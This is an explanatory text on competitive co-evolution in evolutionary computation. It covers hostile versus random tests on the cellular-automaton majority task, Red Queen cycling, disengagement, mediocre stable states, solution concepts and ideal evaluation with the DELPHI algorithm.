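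## Can hostile tests break a shortcut that random tests reward?

In 2002 Pagie and Mitchell compared hostile tests with random tests on a task that has a shortcut. Their random tests were new in every generation, so the experiment can separate the effect of changing the tests from the effect of changing them in response to the candidates' mistakes.

### Finding a majority with local rules

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all update together by the same rule. In this task the row has 149 cells, joined at the ends to form a ring, and each cell is either 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of the three cells on each side. Seven cells can form 2^7 = 128 patterns, so each candidate solution is a list of 128 digits that gives the next state for every pattern. A test case is a starting string of 149 digits.

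The automaton has 320 steps to turn every cell to 1 if the string has more 1s than 0s, and to 0 otherwise. A row that is still mixed at the end counts as wrong. Researchers call this task density classification because a string's density is its share of 1s. The scoring rule is sound, since a computer can easily count the 1s in the string and check the final row.

Counting is much harder for the automaton itself, because information moves at most three cells per step and no central controller collects it. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested the obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority state of the seven cells around it, in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. It scored zero. Small areas become all 0s or all 1s, but neither spreads where two such areas meet, so the row never becomes uniform. In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no local rule of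 this kind can classify strings of every length perfectly.

### A shortcut that is usually right

Earlier searches had found three kinds of strategy. The simplest turns every string into the same answer, all 0s or all 1s, and is right about half the time.

A block-expanding automaton has a default answer, say 0. But if the string contains a long enough block of 1s, usually seven or more in a row, the block grows until it fills the ring. This shortcut is often right because long blocks of 1s are more common in strings with many 1s, though the automaton does nothing like counting.

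Signalling automata, which Pagie and Mitchell call particle strategies, do better. Their moving patterns carry information about the density of one area to other parts of the ring, and collisions between these patterns help determine the final answer.

Pagie and Mitchell measured the quality of an automaton on 10,000 strings that the search never used. Each digit in these strings was equally likely to be 0 or 1. Block-expanding automata typically score between 0.55 and 0.72 on this test, and signalling automata 0.72 or more.

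A simplified version of the shortcut shows why it can look better than this during a search. Suppose an automaton outputs 1 if the string contains seven 1s in a row, and 0 otherwise. We can calculate how often it is right for a random string with a given number of 1s.

| Number of 1s out of 149 | Correct answer | Chance of seven 1s in a row | Shortcut is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 2% | 98% |
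| 60 | 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 74 | 0 | 43% | 57% |
| 75 | 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 89 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 104 | 1 | over 99% | over 99% |

The shortcut is reliable on lopsided strings but close to guessing on balanced ones. About 95% of the strings in the independent measure are balanced, with between 63 and 86 1s, and the simplified shortcut gets about 64% of all the strings in that measure right. Pagie and Mitchell's search drew its random tests from a different distribution, in which every density from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Only about one in six of those tests is balanced, and the shortcut gets about 93% of all the random tests right.

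On nine such tests, the shortcut passes all nine about half the time. A perfect automaton would pass only 0.6 more tests on average. The random tests favour a better strategy, but so weakly that luck often determines which of two automata survives.

Drawing random tests from the harder distribution would make the shortcut's weakness more visible, but it could stop the search from getting started. If the tests are too hard, all weak strategies score equally badly and selection can't favor the better ones. Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield (2000) were aware of this problem when they studied the same task in *Resource sharing and coevolution in evolving cellular automata*.

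### Hostile strings against fresh random strings

Pagie and Mitchell placed one automaton and one string in each cell of a 30 by 30 grid with joined edges. As in Williams's runs with local parasites, each automaton faced the nine nearest strings, and neighbouring automata competed for each place on the grid. An automaton's score was the number of strings it classified correctly. The winner's copy could mutate, but there was no recombination. Each run lasted 5,000 generations, and each version of the experiment had 100 runs.

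In the co-evolving version, the strings went through the same kind of selection and mutation. A string scored zero if the automaton at its location classified it correctly, and otherwise scored the distance between its density and one half. This rule gave higher scores to strings that should have been easy to classify but still caused errors. An error-causing string with 74 ones scored 0.003, while one with 41 ones scored 0.225. Without such a rule, strings could become more and more balanced until every automaton failed on them.

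In the version with random tests, the program discarded all 900 strings after every generation and drew new ones. Everything else was the same. Both versions used 40.5 million tests per run, so extra computation can't explain a difference between them, as it might in Hillis's experiment. Neighbouring automata also shared most of their tests in both versions, so test sharing can't explain a difference either, as it might in Williams's function-fitting study, where only the programs facing parasites shared tests with their neighbours.

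Every run of both versions produced block-expanding automata. With co-evolving strings, 86 of the 100 runs went on to produce a signalling automaton, but only 2 did with fresh random strings, a difference too large to be due to chance.

The version with random tests lost even though its tests changed far more. It drew every string anew in each generation, while the co-evolving version copied earlier strings and changed an average of half a digit in each. Drawing new strings from an unchanging distribution is still a fixed evaluation, and it did not protect the search from the shortcut. New draws prevent candidates from memorising particular strings, but a block-expanding automaton relies on a correlation between blocks and majorities, which is present in every draw from the same distribution.

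### Deceptive blocks

The co-evolving strings broke the correlation. A string can have a clear majority of 0s and still contain seven 1s in a row, and the shortcut then gives the wrong answer. Such strings rarely arise at random. When 41 of the 149 bits are 1s, fewer than 1% of strings have a block that long. But they score highly against automata that expand blocks, so copies of them spread.

Pagie and Mitchell looked for these deceptive patterns, which they defined as blocks of at least seven equal digits that had less than a 1% chance of occurring in a random string of the same density. In the evolutionary run they examined, deceptive blocks became much more common than expected by chance while block-expanding automata were the best in the population. An automaton that was even partly resistant to these blocks had a clear advantage over its neighbours, which it wouldn't have had on random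 strings.

They also compared how well the automata did on the evolved strings and on random strings with the same densities. From the time block-expanding automata appeared until the end of the run, the automata did worse on the evolved strings. The two scores would have been equal if the evolved strings had been difficult only because they were balanced, so the arrangement of the digits was also causing errors.

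### When only the density can evolve

In a third version of the experiment, Pagie and Mitchell measured how much the arrangement of 1s in a string mattered by making the second population consist of densities instead of strings. Each generation, the program made a new random string for every density, so a successful arrangement could not pass to the next generation. A mutation raised or lowered the number of 1s by one. They found signalling automata in 23 of 100 runs.

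| Tests | What responds to the automata | Runs with a signalling automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random strings | nothing | 2 of 100 |
| Fresh strings with evolving densities | the share of 1s | 23 of 100 |
| Co-evolving strings | the share of 1s and their arrangement | 86 of 100 |

Adapting the difficulty already helps. In a typical run of the third version, the densities were not too hard for the early automata and moved closer to one half as the automata improved. By the last generation, most densities were around 0.48 and 0.55. The search therefore gets the balanced strings that expose weak strategies only once the automata are good enough to benefit from them.

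The larger increase, from 23 runs to 86, came when particular arrangements could be preserved. That fits the deceptive-blocks explanation, although Pagie and Mitchell thought other mechanisms probably contributed too. Diversity may be one of them. With co-evolving strings, older and weaker strategies remained alongside the best one, while with random strings the first clearly better automaton took over the population. The third version fell in between. Pagie and Mitchell couldn't tell whether the diversity caused the success or resulted from it.

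### The cost of hostile tests

The most successful version did not produce the best automata. In runs that produced a signalling automaton, the best automaton scored an average of 0.76 on the independent strings when whole strings evolved, and 0.80 when only densities evolved. Pagie and Mitchell attribute the lower score to over-specialisation. Hostile strings are unusual, so automata that adapt to them can lose accuracy on ordinary strings.

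A test on five signalling automata from the end of one run supports this. Pagie and Mitchell tested them on the strings from each earlier generation of that run. The automata did better on strings from the block-expanding period than on random strings of the same density. The deceptive blocks that had caused errors in earlier automata therefore helped these five, so their answers still depended on blocks. The automata did much worse on later strings than on random ones, because the later strings had evolved patterns that exploited weaknesses in signalling automata as well.

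The averages are weaker evidence because they leave out the runs that failed. Evolving densities produced only 23 successful runs, which may have been the luckiest ones. The 86 successes with evolving strings include many that might have failed under a less effective method. If the scores of those 86 followed a bell curve with the reported spread of 0.04, the best 23 would average about 0.81. Evolving strings may therefore have added many mediocre successes without making the best ones worse. The test on the five automata shows that specialisation occurred, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show how much accuracy was lost.

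Either way, a score on hostile tests is a poor guide to an automaton's quality. Yo and de Jong (2007), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured this on a version of the task small enough to test completely. Their automata had nine cells, so there were only 512 possible starting strings, and each cell's next state depended on five cells instead of seven. They evolved 100 automata against 64 strings and, in every generation, compared each automaton's score on those strings with its score on all 512. The two scores agreed well at first, when the strings were random, but less well as the strings evolved. In some generations of individual runs the correlation was negative, so automata that scored higher on the 64 strings tended to score lower on all 512.

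Co-evolution still found better automata than complete testing for the same number of tests, because testing on 64 strings meant each generation needed only an eighth as many tests. The results also depended on how the strings were scored. Yo and de Jong tried four methods, and the best gave strings extra credit for telling apart automata that few other strings could. This method kept the two scores in closest agreement and was the only one that improved as fast per generation as complete testing. On another problem, evolving programs that determine whether a string has an odd number of 1s, complete testing beat all four. Yo and de Jong suspected that their settings were badly suited to that problem.

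### Hostile tests or resource sharing?

Werfel, Mitchell and Crutchfield reached a less favourable conclusion about co-evolution on the same task. They were responding to *Coevolutionary Learning* (Juillé and Pollack, 1998), which reported much better automata than earlier searches had found and credited co-evolution. The best of these automata scored about 0.86. *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem* (Verel, Collard and colleagues, 2007) reported that this was still the best known result, whereas an ordinary search had found high-performing automata in only 9 of 300 runs. *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces* (Wolz and de Oliveira) has since reported a few thousand better ones.

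Juillé and Pollack also used resource sharing, which gives an automaton more credit for strings that few others classify correctly. To find out which technique was responsible, Werfel and colleagues copied their settings and ran three versions of the search about 50 times each. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one automaton reached each score on an independent set of strings.

| Version | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
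|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 29% | 18% | 6% |
| Random strings with resource sharing | 43% | 37% | 10% |
| Co-evolution with resource sharing | 47% | 45% | 27% |

At 0.70 and 0.75, resource sharing accounts for most of the improvement, and Werfel and colleagues concluded that it was the key technique. At 0.80, co-evolution accounts for most of it, adding 17 percentage points to the 4 gained from resource sharing. There were too few runs to be confident in either pattern. If resource sharing had no effect, a difference as large as the one at 0.75 would still occur about 7% of the time, and the same is true for co-evolution at 0.80.

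The experiment also lacks a version with co-evolution alone. Werfel and colleagues considered it unnecessary because Paredis had already tried co-evolution on this task in *Coevolving Cellular Automata* (1997), where the two populations oscillated without producing good automata. They counted the success rate of co-evolution alone as 0% and inferred that co-evolution helps only when combined with resource sharing. But they acknowledged that Paredis had used a somewhat different form of co-evolution. Pagie and Mitchell later succeeded in 86% of runs without resource sharing, so the inference doesn't hold for every kind of co-evolution.

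The two studies, which share Mitchell as an author, differ in ways that could explain their results. Werfel and colleagues used no grid, so one type of automaton could quickly take over the entire population. They measured variety by counting the digits in which pairs of automata differed. In the example runs, variety fell over time with random strings, stayed roughly constant with resource sharing, and rose when they added co-evolution. On a grid, new types spread only from neighbour to neighbour, which slows takeovers. Resource sharing may therefore have provided a protection against takeovers that Pagie and Mitchell's search already got from its grid. It isn't a general substitute for hostile tests, since it rarely led to a correct program on the function-fitting task.

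The tests probably differed as well. Pagie and Mitchell compare their version with evolving densities to the methods of Werfel and colleagues and of Juillé and Pollack. If those studies also generated new random strings from evolving densities, their tests could not have preserved deceptive blocks. Werfel and colleagues would then have measured the benefit of adapting test difficulty, and their results would provide little evidence about tests that target a particular shortcut.

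On the other hand, Werfel and colleagues' results suggest that Pagie and Mitchell's figure of 2% understates what random tests can do. A run took about 40 million tests in both studies, but Werfel and colleagues tested 200 automata on 200 strings each for 1,000 generations. In 18% of their runs, random strings alone produced an automaton scoring at least 0.75. The larger number of tests per automaton probably helped, because an advantage of 0.6 of a test in nine becomes about 14 tests in 200, which selection can act on much more reliably. The studies also differed in their populations and in how automata reproduced, so the number of tests per automaton may not be the only cause.

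Hostile strings still did much better than this, at least in finding signalling automata. But neither study combined resource sharing with strings whose arrangement could evolve, or tested such strings without a grid, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 86% success rate depended on local neighbourhoods that kept any one strategy from taking over.

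## How do co-evolving tests go wrong?

Hillis credited his parasites with keeping the population of networks changing, but a population can change in every generation without improving. De Jong points out in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that opponents that merely change over time don't guarantee overall progress. In the four-input example, hostile tests kept two faulty networks in the population, and crossing the two gave a correct one. If the correct network never appears, the two faulty ones keep alternating as the more common network.

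### Red Queen cycling

Suppose a search contains only two strains of candidate. Strain A passes only tests of class a, and strain B passes only tests of class b. Let h be the share of A among the candidates and p the share of class a among the tests. An A candidate passes a random test with probability p, and a B candidate with probability 1 − p. A class a test defeats a random candidate with probability 1 − h, and a class b test with probability h. If everything reproduces in proportion to its score, the shares in the next generation are:

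h′ = hp / (hp + (1 − h)(1 − p))

p′ = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h)

The table starts with equal numbers of A and B and slightly more tests of class a.

| Generation | Share of A (h) | Share of class a (p) | Candidates' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
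| 6 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

A spreads while class a tests are common. Class b tests then spread because they defeat A, which gives B the advantage until class a tests return and the cycle repeats. The candidates don't improve, since an A candidate in generation 8 passes exactly the same tests as one in generation 0. This is called Red Queen cycling, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

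The swings also get wider. If u = h/(1 − h) and v = p/(1 − p) are the odds, the two equations become u′ = uv and v′ = v/u. On a plot of log u against log v, the point moves an eighth of a turn around the centre each generation, and its distance from the centre grows by a factor of √2. A full cycle therefore takes eight generations and makes the swings 16 times larger. By generation 10, only about one candidate in 430,000 belongs to B. In a population the size of Hillis's, B would probably have died out by then. Class b tests would defeat every remaining candidate and take over.

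A candidate that passes both classes would end the cycle, because it would always get full marks. Cycling is therefore most dangerous where such a candidate is hard to reach or doesn't exist. The majority task is an example, since no local rule can classify every string. Paredis found that his automata and strings oscillated on this task, and in *Coevolving Cellular Automata* he proposed fixing this by replacing the evolving strings with random ones. This ends the cycle by giving up hostile tests. But in Pagie and Mitchell's later experiment, fresh random strings rarely led to a signalling automaton.

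Cycling also occurs outside cellular automata. Simione and Nolfi (2019) describe it as the most common outcome of experiments with competing populations, which repeatedly abandon and rediscover similar strategies. A candidate gains nothing from beating opponents that are no longer around, so it can lose that ability without penalty. The usual solution is to keep an archive of old opponents, which the next section covers.

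### Disengagement

When one side always wins, every candidate gets the same score, so selection has nothing to act on and harmful mutations build up. This is called disengagement, and selection among the tests can cause it. Suppose most tests defeat every candidate, but some candidates can still pass a few. Only those few tests distinguish between candidates, but they score lower than the unbeatable ones and so leave fewer copies.

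*Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002) proposed rewarding parasites for beating hosts often but not always. A cold spreads through contact between people, so it spreads further if it leaves its host well enough to go out.

They demonstrated the problem with a contest. Each of 25 hosts was a string of 100 binary digits, and the player with more 1s won. The 25 parasites had an advantage because each had two strings, and a position counted if either string had a 1 there. Under random mutation alone, hosts drift towards 50 ones and parasites towards 75. With ordinary scoring, both sides improved quickly at first, but then the parasites pulled away. The populations were disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450, and both drifted back to those levels. When each parasite had three strings, the populations disengaged almost immediately and never recovered.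 With the gentler scoring, they stayed engaged in every run, and both parasites and hosts ended up with more 1s.

Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, his doctoral thesis, gives a general formula for a parasite's fitness:

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Here x is the parasite's number of wins divided by the highest number of wins by any parasite in the same generation. Fitness peaks when x equals λ, so a lower λ favors parasites that win less often.

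| Wins compared with the best parasite | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The formula can't re-engage populations that have already disengaged. If every parasite wins every contest, then x is 1 for all of them, so their fitness is equal. Cartlidge tested this by starting the two populations far apart, and λ made no difference to how long they took to engage. They had to drift close enough to engage by chance.

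Gentler parasites also put less pressure on the hosts to improve. Cartlidge measured this effect by having a single population compete against itself, so that it couldn't disengage. After 600 generations, its members averaged 99.1% ones with λ = 1, 94.8% with λ = 0.75 and 75.1% with λ = 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest λ that keeps the populations engaged, which differs between problems and probably between stages of a run.

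Cartlidge also tried random opponents in the original contest. Hosts stayed at about 60% ones, because few random opponents were close enough in strength to separate one host from another. With co-evolving parasites, hosts reached around 90% while the two populations were engaged but drifted down to 50% when they disengaged. So co-evolving tests can do worse than random ones if they spend long enough disengaged.

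Cartlidge and Bullock then evolved sorting networks with 13 inputs and 45 comparators, the fewest known to work. Each parasite was a set of 40 lists to sort. They judged the networks on every possible input, a measure not used in selection, and averaged 30 runs for each setting. With equal computation, gentler parasites produced better networks when the populations had 25 members, and the advantage shrank as the populations grew to 100. This fits the explanation, because all the members of one population are less likely to beat all the members of another when the populations are large. The thesis extended the comparison to populations of 225. In populations that were not arranged on a grid, fully hostile parasites did no better than random tests until the populations reached 100 members.

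Cartlidge and Bullock call these results suggestive but not conclusive. Cartlidge says long disengaged periods were visible in individual runs, but he doesn't show them. The populations were also far smaller than Hillis's 65,536 networks, and disengagement should be much less likely in a population that large.

### When one side has the easier task

Disengagement is more likely if one side can improve faster than the other. Early in a search for sorting networks, finding a test that a network fails is much easier than finding a network that passes it. Olsson's *A Host-Parasite Genetic Algorithm for Asymmetric Tasks* (1998) describes an algorithm that evolves one side at a time, for as long as that side needs. It evolves the networks against fixed tests until one network passes them all. It then fixes the networks and evolves the tests until every network fails at least one. It saves the successful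 network and the test that defeated it, so that later opponents face them too.

Olsson tried this with 30 networks and 30 tests and recorded how many generations each side needed on average.

| Inputs | To find a test that defeats the best network | To evolve a network that passes that test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | fewer than 4 | 218 |
| 7 | 10 | 535 |

Only 2–3% of all generations went to the tests. An ordinary co-evolutionary search gives tests and solutions the same number of generations. Olsson's later paper, *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces*, calls this a hidden assumption. He argued that most of the tests such a search evolves are redundant.

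His algorithm evaluated fewer than two-thirds as many individuals before finding a solution, but it ran more contests between networks and tests because each contest scored only the side that was evolving. An ordinary search uses each contest to score both sides. The results therefore don't show that his algorithm saves computation.

The balance between networks and tests may also shift as networks improve. Six inputs give only 64 binary strings, 57 of them unsorted, so it is easy to find a test that even a nearly correct network fails. With 16 inputs, a network may fail on just 10 of 65,536 strings, and finding one of those could become harder than improving the network. Olsson's algorithm can adapt to this because it keeps evolving whichever side is behind.

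### The ideal trainer

Juillé and Pollack wanted to prevent tests from being too easy or too hard. They described an ideal trainer, which gives candidates problems they can nearly solve and makes the problems harder as the candidates improve. In *Coevolutionary Learning* they applied their approach to the majority task. They knew that balanced strings are the hardest to classify, so they scored the strings in a way that kept them from becoming too balanced. According to Cartlidge, they needed this scoring even though they also used resource sharing.

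This approach requires a known scale of difficulty, which many problems don't have. Cartlidge describes a more general method that Ficici and Pollack proposed in 1998, with one population of tests and two of candidates. A test scores well if the "friendly" candidates pass it and the "hostile" ones fail it, so an impossible test doesn't score well. Cartlidge objects that the method is complicated and assumes a test can be easy for one population and hard for the other at the same time.

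Keeping tests at the right difficulty doesn't guarantee progress. In the two-strain model, each test separates the candidates perfectly, since one strain passes and the other fails, but the populations still cycle. A good trainer also has to favour candidates whose abilities can be built on. Knowledge of the task can help identify them. On the majority task, for example, success on more balanced strings usually reflects a better strategy.

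Holding tests back could also make gaming harder to detect. If every candidate relies on the same shortcut, a test that exposes it will defeat them all. With λ = 0.5, that test has a fitness of zero, the same as a test that every candidate passes, so selection removes it and candidates can keep using the shortcut. The risk is smaller with λ = 0.75, which gives the same test a fitness of 0.89.

### Stable mediocrity and collusion

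Two populations can also settle into a state in which both do reasonably well and neither improves. Researchers call this a mediocre stable state, and Ficici and Pollack were among those who discussed it in 1998. Cartlidge gives the example of two populations of chess programs that take turns playing White. If every program loses whenever it plays Black, every program wins half its games. A program that plays well would also win about half its games against equals, so selection may do little to favor good play. This is collusion, although it requires no intent to cooperate.

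Cartlidge studied such states with a coin-toss game. Each parasite is a string of 100 letters, all H or T, and tosses heads with a probability that rises with its number x of Hs:

P(heads) = ½(1 + tanh((x − 50)/7))

A parasite with 50 Hs is unpredictable, but one with 57 Hs tosses heads 88% of the time. A host is also a string of 100 letters. After a toss of heads, it wins if it has an H in at least 30 of the places where the parasite has one. After tails, the same rule applies to Ts. A host of all Hs wins after almost every toss of heads and loses after every toss of tails. To be a generalist, a host needs its letters in the right places. Against a parasite with 50 of each letter, a random mixture usually loses after either toss, since it matches only about 25 of the Hs and 25 of the Ts.

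Cartlidge tried two settings of λ, each with and without resource sharing.

| Parasites | Resource sharing | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | no | hosts keep switching between mostly Hs and mostly Ts |
| λ = 1 | yes | half the hosts specialise in heads and half in tails |
| λ = 0.5 | no | hosts become generalists |
| λ = 0.5 | yes | hosts first split into specialists, then become generalists |

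Resource sharing stopped the cycling but led to a mediocre stable state. The specialists and the parasites each won about half their contests, even though no individual host could beat the opposite toss. Parasites that moved away from an even mixture became predictable and lost more often, so neither side could easily leave this state. As on the majority task, resource sharing preserved variety, but here the variety consisted of two poor strategies that together covered all the tosses.

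With λ = 0.5, the parasites didn't win often enough to force hosts to specialise, and generalists had time to develop. Cartlidge shows one typical run for each combination and doesn't say how often each outcome occurred. He knew of no method designed specifically to prevent mediocre stable states.

One of the best-known successes of co-evolution may have depended on a game that makes such states unlikely. In 1996 Pollack and Blair trained a neural network to play backgammon by pitting a champion against slightly altered copies of itself. A challenger at first had to win three games out of four. Even then it didn't replace the champion, which moved only 5% of the way towards it:

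champion := 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

Small steps preserved most of the champion's decisions, so a weak challenger that happened to win could do little damage. Cartlidge reports that researchers attributed the success largely to backgammon itself, especially its dice and the way a losing position can turn into a winning one. The dice keep producing new positions, so two players can't easily settle into a fixed pattern of wins and losses. He adds that co-evolution has had less striking results in other games.

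### How separate neighbourhoods damp cycling

Cycling is most damaging when the whole population swings together. If two regions start the two-strain model with p = 0.60 and p = 0.40, their swings mirror each other. A is rare in one region when B is rare in the other, so each strain's overall share stays at one half. Occasional migrants can then bring back a strain that has died out locally. This preserves the two parents that could produce a candidate that passes both classes of test, though migration doesn't itself create one.

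Real bacteria behave similarly. Cartlidge describes an experiment by Kerr and colleagues (2002) with three strains of *E. coli*. One produces a toxin, another is sensitive to it but grows fastest, and the third is resistant and grows at an intermediate rate. Each can displace one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a Petri dish, where bacteria interact only with their neighbours, all three strains survived, each moving across the dish as it displaced another.

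Pagie and Hogeweg (2000) argue that co-evolution succeeds when what selection has favoured over many tests and generations gradually comes together in one individual, and that cycling prevents this. They found that automata evolving on a grid could build up gains in this way. De Boer's experiment supports this explanation, since most of his runs failed when he kept mixing the population.

A grid can also make disengagement worse. In Cartlidge's sorting-network experiments, the same lines of hosts and parasites met repeatedly, which let parasites specialise in their neighbours' weaknesses. Gentler parasites produced better networks than fully hostile ones at every population size he tried, including 225, where he had expected disengagement to be less of a problem. Each of his networks faced only the parasite in its own cell, while Williams's programs faced nine. With only one opponent, a network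 has less chance of meeting a test it can pass.

### Why an independent measure is necessary

The scores used for selection can't show whether candidates are improving. In the two-strain model, no candidate gains an ability between generations 3 and 5, but the average score rises from 43% to 72% because strain B has become common while most tests are of class b. Similarly, chess programs that take turns losing win half their games, as evenly matched experts would.

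Disengagement is easier to notice because all the scores become the same, but identical scores don't measure how good the candidates are. If every network gets full marks, the networks may be perfect or the tests may have become too easy. Perfect networks can even cause the tests to become too easy, because all tests then score zero and drift, probably becoming easier. Flaws can then return to the networks without lowering their scores.

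Cartlidge compares the problem to school exams. By 2003, pass rates for A-levels, the exams that English and Welsh pupils take at the end of school, had risen for 21 years in a row. Better pupils or easier exams could explain the rise, and because the exams changed along with the teaching, nobody could tell which from the pass rates alone. He suggests giving a small group of pupils the same secret exam every year.

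For a small sorting network, the complete set of binary strings can serve as that exam. Backgammon has too many positions for a complete test, so Pollack and Blair played their first 35,000 champions against PUBEVAL, a strong public program not used in training. Each match lasted 200 games. A fixed opponent is useful only while some candidates do better against it than others. If every new champion beat PUBEVAL in nearly all 200 games, Pollack and Blair would need a stronger opponent to tell whether the champions were still improving.

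## When does beating the current tests mean real progress?

The results of testing candidates form a table G, with a row for every possible candidate and a column for every possible test. G(x, t) = 1 if candidate x passes test t, and G(x, t) = 0 if it fails. A search covers only the candidates and tests it has generated. Beating the current tests means real progress if those few tests rank the candidates in the same order as all possible tests would.

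This is a small part of the table for four-input sorting. The complete network is (1,2), (3,4), (1,3), (2,4), (2,3), and each of the other networks lacks one of these comparators.

| Network | 0101 | 1101 | 0100 | 1100 | Passes out of all 16 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without (2,3) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Without (1,3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Without (2,4) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

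### Several meanings of "best"

If the complete network hasn't evolved yet, which of the other three is best depends on how we compare them. The network without (1,3) and the one without (2,4) tie for the highest average over all 16 strings, but the network without (2,3) has the highest average over the four strings shown. If we judge each network by its worst result, all three tie, because each fails at least one string. The worst result is more informative when tests give graded marks. We could also require the best network to pass every string that any rival passes, but none of the three does.

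A co-evolutionary method has to choose one of these standards, and researchers call the chosen standard its solution concept. Until the method has one, progress is undefined, as de Jong points out in *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (2004).

The choice of solution concept matters even if an algorithm remembers everything it finds. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, imagined such an algorithm regularly reporting its best solution so far. He showed that whether the reports improve steadily depends on the solution concept, and that the conventional algorithm's concept doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

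Choosing the network with the highest average score can return a search to an answer it has already rejected, even if the search discards nothing. Suppose a search has only two networks, one without (2,3) and one without (1,3), and the first test it finds is 0101. Only the network without (1,3) passes, so the search reports that one. The search then finds 1100 and 1101, and the network without (2,3) leads by two passes to one. After it finds 0110, 1001 and 1010, the network without (1,3) leads by four to two, and the search reports it again.

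### Tests that tell candidates apart

Dominance avoids these reversals because it doesn't add up passes. One candidate dominates another if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. The complete network dominates the three faulty ones, but none of the faulty ones dominates another. Pareto co-evolution, a family of methods that treat each test as a separate objective, looks for candidates that no other candidate dominates.

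This also suggests scoring tests by the distinctions they draw. A test distinguishes x from y if x passes it and y fails. A test that every candidate fails draws no distinctions, so it scores zero. The usual adversarial scoring, which rewards a test for each candidate that fails it, gives the same test the highest score and can cause disengagement.

But the test that draws the most distinctions can still be redundant. In the table, 1100 draws four, because two networks pass it and two fail, while each of the other strings draws three. But 1100 doesn't distinguish the network without (1,3) from the one without (2,4). The other three strings together draw every distinction that any of the 16 strings could draw between these networks, so 1100 adds none. A good scoring method therefore has to reward distinctions that few other tests draw, as the best of Yo and de Jong's four methods did.

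Many tests examine the same skill and differ only in difficulty. Jaśkowski and Krawiec describe groups of such tests, which can share a single axis. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives an example from Nim, a game in which players take matches from rows and whoever takes the last one wins. With one row of one match and another of three, the second player has nine strategies that produce different results, but two axes can represent all nine.

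### Ideal evaluation

*Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (De Jong and Pollack, 2004) proves that a limited set of tests can be used to evaluate a given group of candidates exactly as the full set would. Their conference paper of the previous year, *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, sets out the argument. It assumes that each candidate has a level of ability on one or more underlying objectives, which the search can't observe. The ideal evaluation would compare candidates by dominance on those objectives.

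The theorem requires that, for any candidates x and y, x is better than y on some objective if and only if x does better than y on some possible test. A set of tests is a complete evaluation set if, whenever one current candidate does better than another on some possible test, it also does better on some test in the set. Dominance between current candidates is then the same on this set as on the hidden objectives.

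To prove this, suppose x dominates y on the complete evaluation set, but y is better on some hidden objective. Then y must do better than x on some possible test, so the complete set must also contain a test on which y does better. This contradicts the assumption that x dominates y. A similar argument works in the other direction.

The set needs at most one test for each ordered pair of candidates, so n² tests are always enough for n candidates. A hundred networks with 32 inputs need fewer than 10,000 tests, out of more than four billion possible binary strings. For Hillis's population of 65,536 networks, the limit is about four billion tests. Only 65,536 strings are needed to test a 16-input network completely, so the limit doesn't guarantee a smaller test set in that case.

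The set also reproduces only the dominance relations between candidates. The strings 0101, 1101 and 0100 form a complete evaluation set for the four networks above, but each faulty network passes two of the three, which hides the difference between 12 and 13 passes overall. The set is also complete only for the current candidates. If every network in the population lacked (2,3), they would all fail 0101, so a complete evaluation set wouldn't need that string to distinguish between them. The same is true of a test that exposes a shortcut every candidate relies on, so ideal evaluation can rank the candidates correctly and still leave their shared flaw undetected.

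### Searching for informative tests

The theorem shows that a suitable set of tests exists, but a search must still find it. De Jong and Pollack's algorithm, DELPHI, evolves tests and treats each distinction a test makes between candidates as an objective. A new candidate can replace an old one only if the new one dominates on the current tests. A new test can replace only its own parent, and only if it makes all of the parent's distinctions and at least one more. This rule for tests stops one successful type from displacing all the others.

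De Jong and Pollack tried DELPHI on a game in which candidates and tests are lists of numbers. A test compares them only at the position where the test's number is highest, and the candidate passes if its number there is at least as high. The goal is to raise all of a candidate's numbers, but if the tests cover only a few positions, the search can neglect the rest. They therefore measured progress by each candidate's lowest number. In the hardest version, with five positions, 86% of the mutations that raised one number lowered another, usually by more. Over 100 runs of each method, only DELPHI and a variant with the same replacement rule for tests kept improving, while the others got worse.

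De Jong later found a weakness in DELPHI by rounding the numbers down to multiples of 0.25 before each comparison. Most small improvements then didn't change the comparison results, and DELPHI stopped making progress because it accepted only candidates that were better than an existing one. The game is also artificial, with objectives the researchers chose and could measure directly, so neither result shows how well the method would work on sorting networks or ordinary programs.

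### Archives of old tests

An archive is a store of past tests or opponents that new candidates must still face. Casas describes an early version, the hall of fame, which Rosin and Belew introduced in 1997. It keeps the best parasite from every generation, and hosts face these as well as the current parasites. Casas also reports an objection from Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots in 1998. As the hall fills up, past opponents may outweigh the current ones and weaken the pressure to deal with new strategies.

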